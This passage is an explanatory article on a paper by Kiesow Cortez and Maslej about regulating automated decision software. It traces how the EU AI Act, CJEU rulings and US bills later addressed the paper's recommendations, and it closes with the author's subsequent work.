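Kiesow Cortez and Maslej conclude that software for decisions in sensitive areas, such as welfare, needs carefully designed rules and a thorough assessment before use. The MiDAS case supports this, since testing the software on old cases would probably have exposed many of the false accusations. But an assessment was not enough at Budapest Bank, which carried one out and went ahead without real safeguards. An assessment helps only if someone independent checks it or can stop the project.

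The paper also calls for more attention to explainability, meaning that people can learn how a system reached its result. It acknowledges that this is difficult for complex models and may conflict with trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice later addressed that conflict, in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to see the material and weigh the competing interests. The New York court had found a similar solution in *Flores*, but only for people already in a lawsuit.

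Finally, they recommend that future agreements between the EU and the United States deal with enforcement as well as shared values. They had in mind the joint roadmap of December 2022, in which both sides promised to develop common terms and ways of measuring AI risks. Clearview's unpaid fines are good evidence for their point, but common definitions would not have helped collect them. Collecting them would take a treaty or some other way to enforce a European regulator's decision in an American court.

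### What happened to the draft laws

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, raised the maximum fine for using a banned practice from the draft's €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover to €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher. For most other violations, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. Smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts.

The Act bans the method Clearview used to build its database. National Journal's *PolicyView* reported that the provisional deal of December 2023 included a ban on broad internet scraping for facial recognition databases, and the final Act kept it.

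The bans took effect in February 2025. The high-risk duties, which matter most for the article, were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member countries agreed on new dates in May 2026. The duties will now apply from December 2027 to systems that assess benefit claims or job applicants, and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. Once they apply, public bodies will have to assess the effects on people's rights before using most high-risk systems, much as Kiesow Cortez and Maslej recommended.

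The definition of AI also changed. The draft included software based on logic and hand-written knowledge, so a system like MiDAS would have counted as AI. The adopted Act covers systems that infer how to produce their results, and its introductory text excludes those that only follow rules written by people. A European version of MiDAS would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although it could do the same damage.

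The GDPR partly fills this gap because its rules on automated decisions apply regardless of the technology used. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An agency whose staff routinely approve the computer's findings could face the same argument.

In the United States, the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made large companies assess the effects of software they use for important decisions, such as those about housing or jobs. Congress did not pass the 2022 bill, and versions introduced in 2023 and 2025 have not become law either. The bill would not have covered MiDAS anyway, because it exempted government agencies.

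The Biden White House published the nonbinding AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It set out five principles, including protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human who can review a decision. In January 2025, the Trump administration removed it from the White House website and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the United States as shifting toward deregulation in 2025 while the EU's first AI bans took effect.

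The authors had expected the United States to regulate sector by sector and noted that cities and states could act first. Their example was a New York City law that requires independent bias audits of hiring software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

### Later work on AI and other technologies

Kiesow Cortez continued to work with the AI Index for at least two more years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* both name her as an affiliated researcher and a contributor to the policy chapter. The 2026 edition does not list her as a researcher or contributor. Contributors could supply data, analysis or advice, so the credits do not show which parts of the chapters were hers.

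In November 2023 Kiesow Cortez turned to quantum technologies. *A Quantum Policy and Ethics Roadmap*, written with Bambauer and colleagues, argues that these technologies will force difficult choices between social goals, and that good policy will depend on how people use them. Like the AI article, the essay aims to help Europe and the United States develop a common framework. She returned to AI in a 2024 working paper on privacy risks.

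She also helped prepare the IAPP's exam for AI governance professionals, which opened in 2024. The IAPP's *Elif Kiesow, AIGP, CIPP/E* lists her on the development board from 2024 to 2026. The exam tests whether candidates understand AI laws and can manage the risks of AI systems inside an organisation, so helping with it extended her earlier work on training privacy staff.

She uses the shorter name Elif Kiesow as executive director of Ethicqual, which works with governments and companies on the responsible use of new technologies. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where she is a research affiliate, she specialises in advising on dual-use risk, the danger that someone will use a beneficial technology to cause harm. Neither profile includes the date she joined Ethicqual or the names of its clients.
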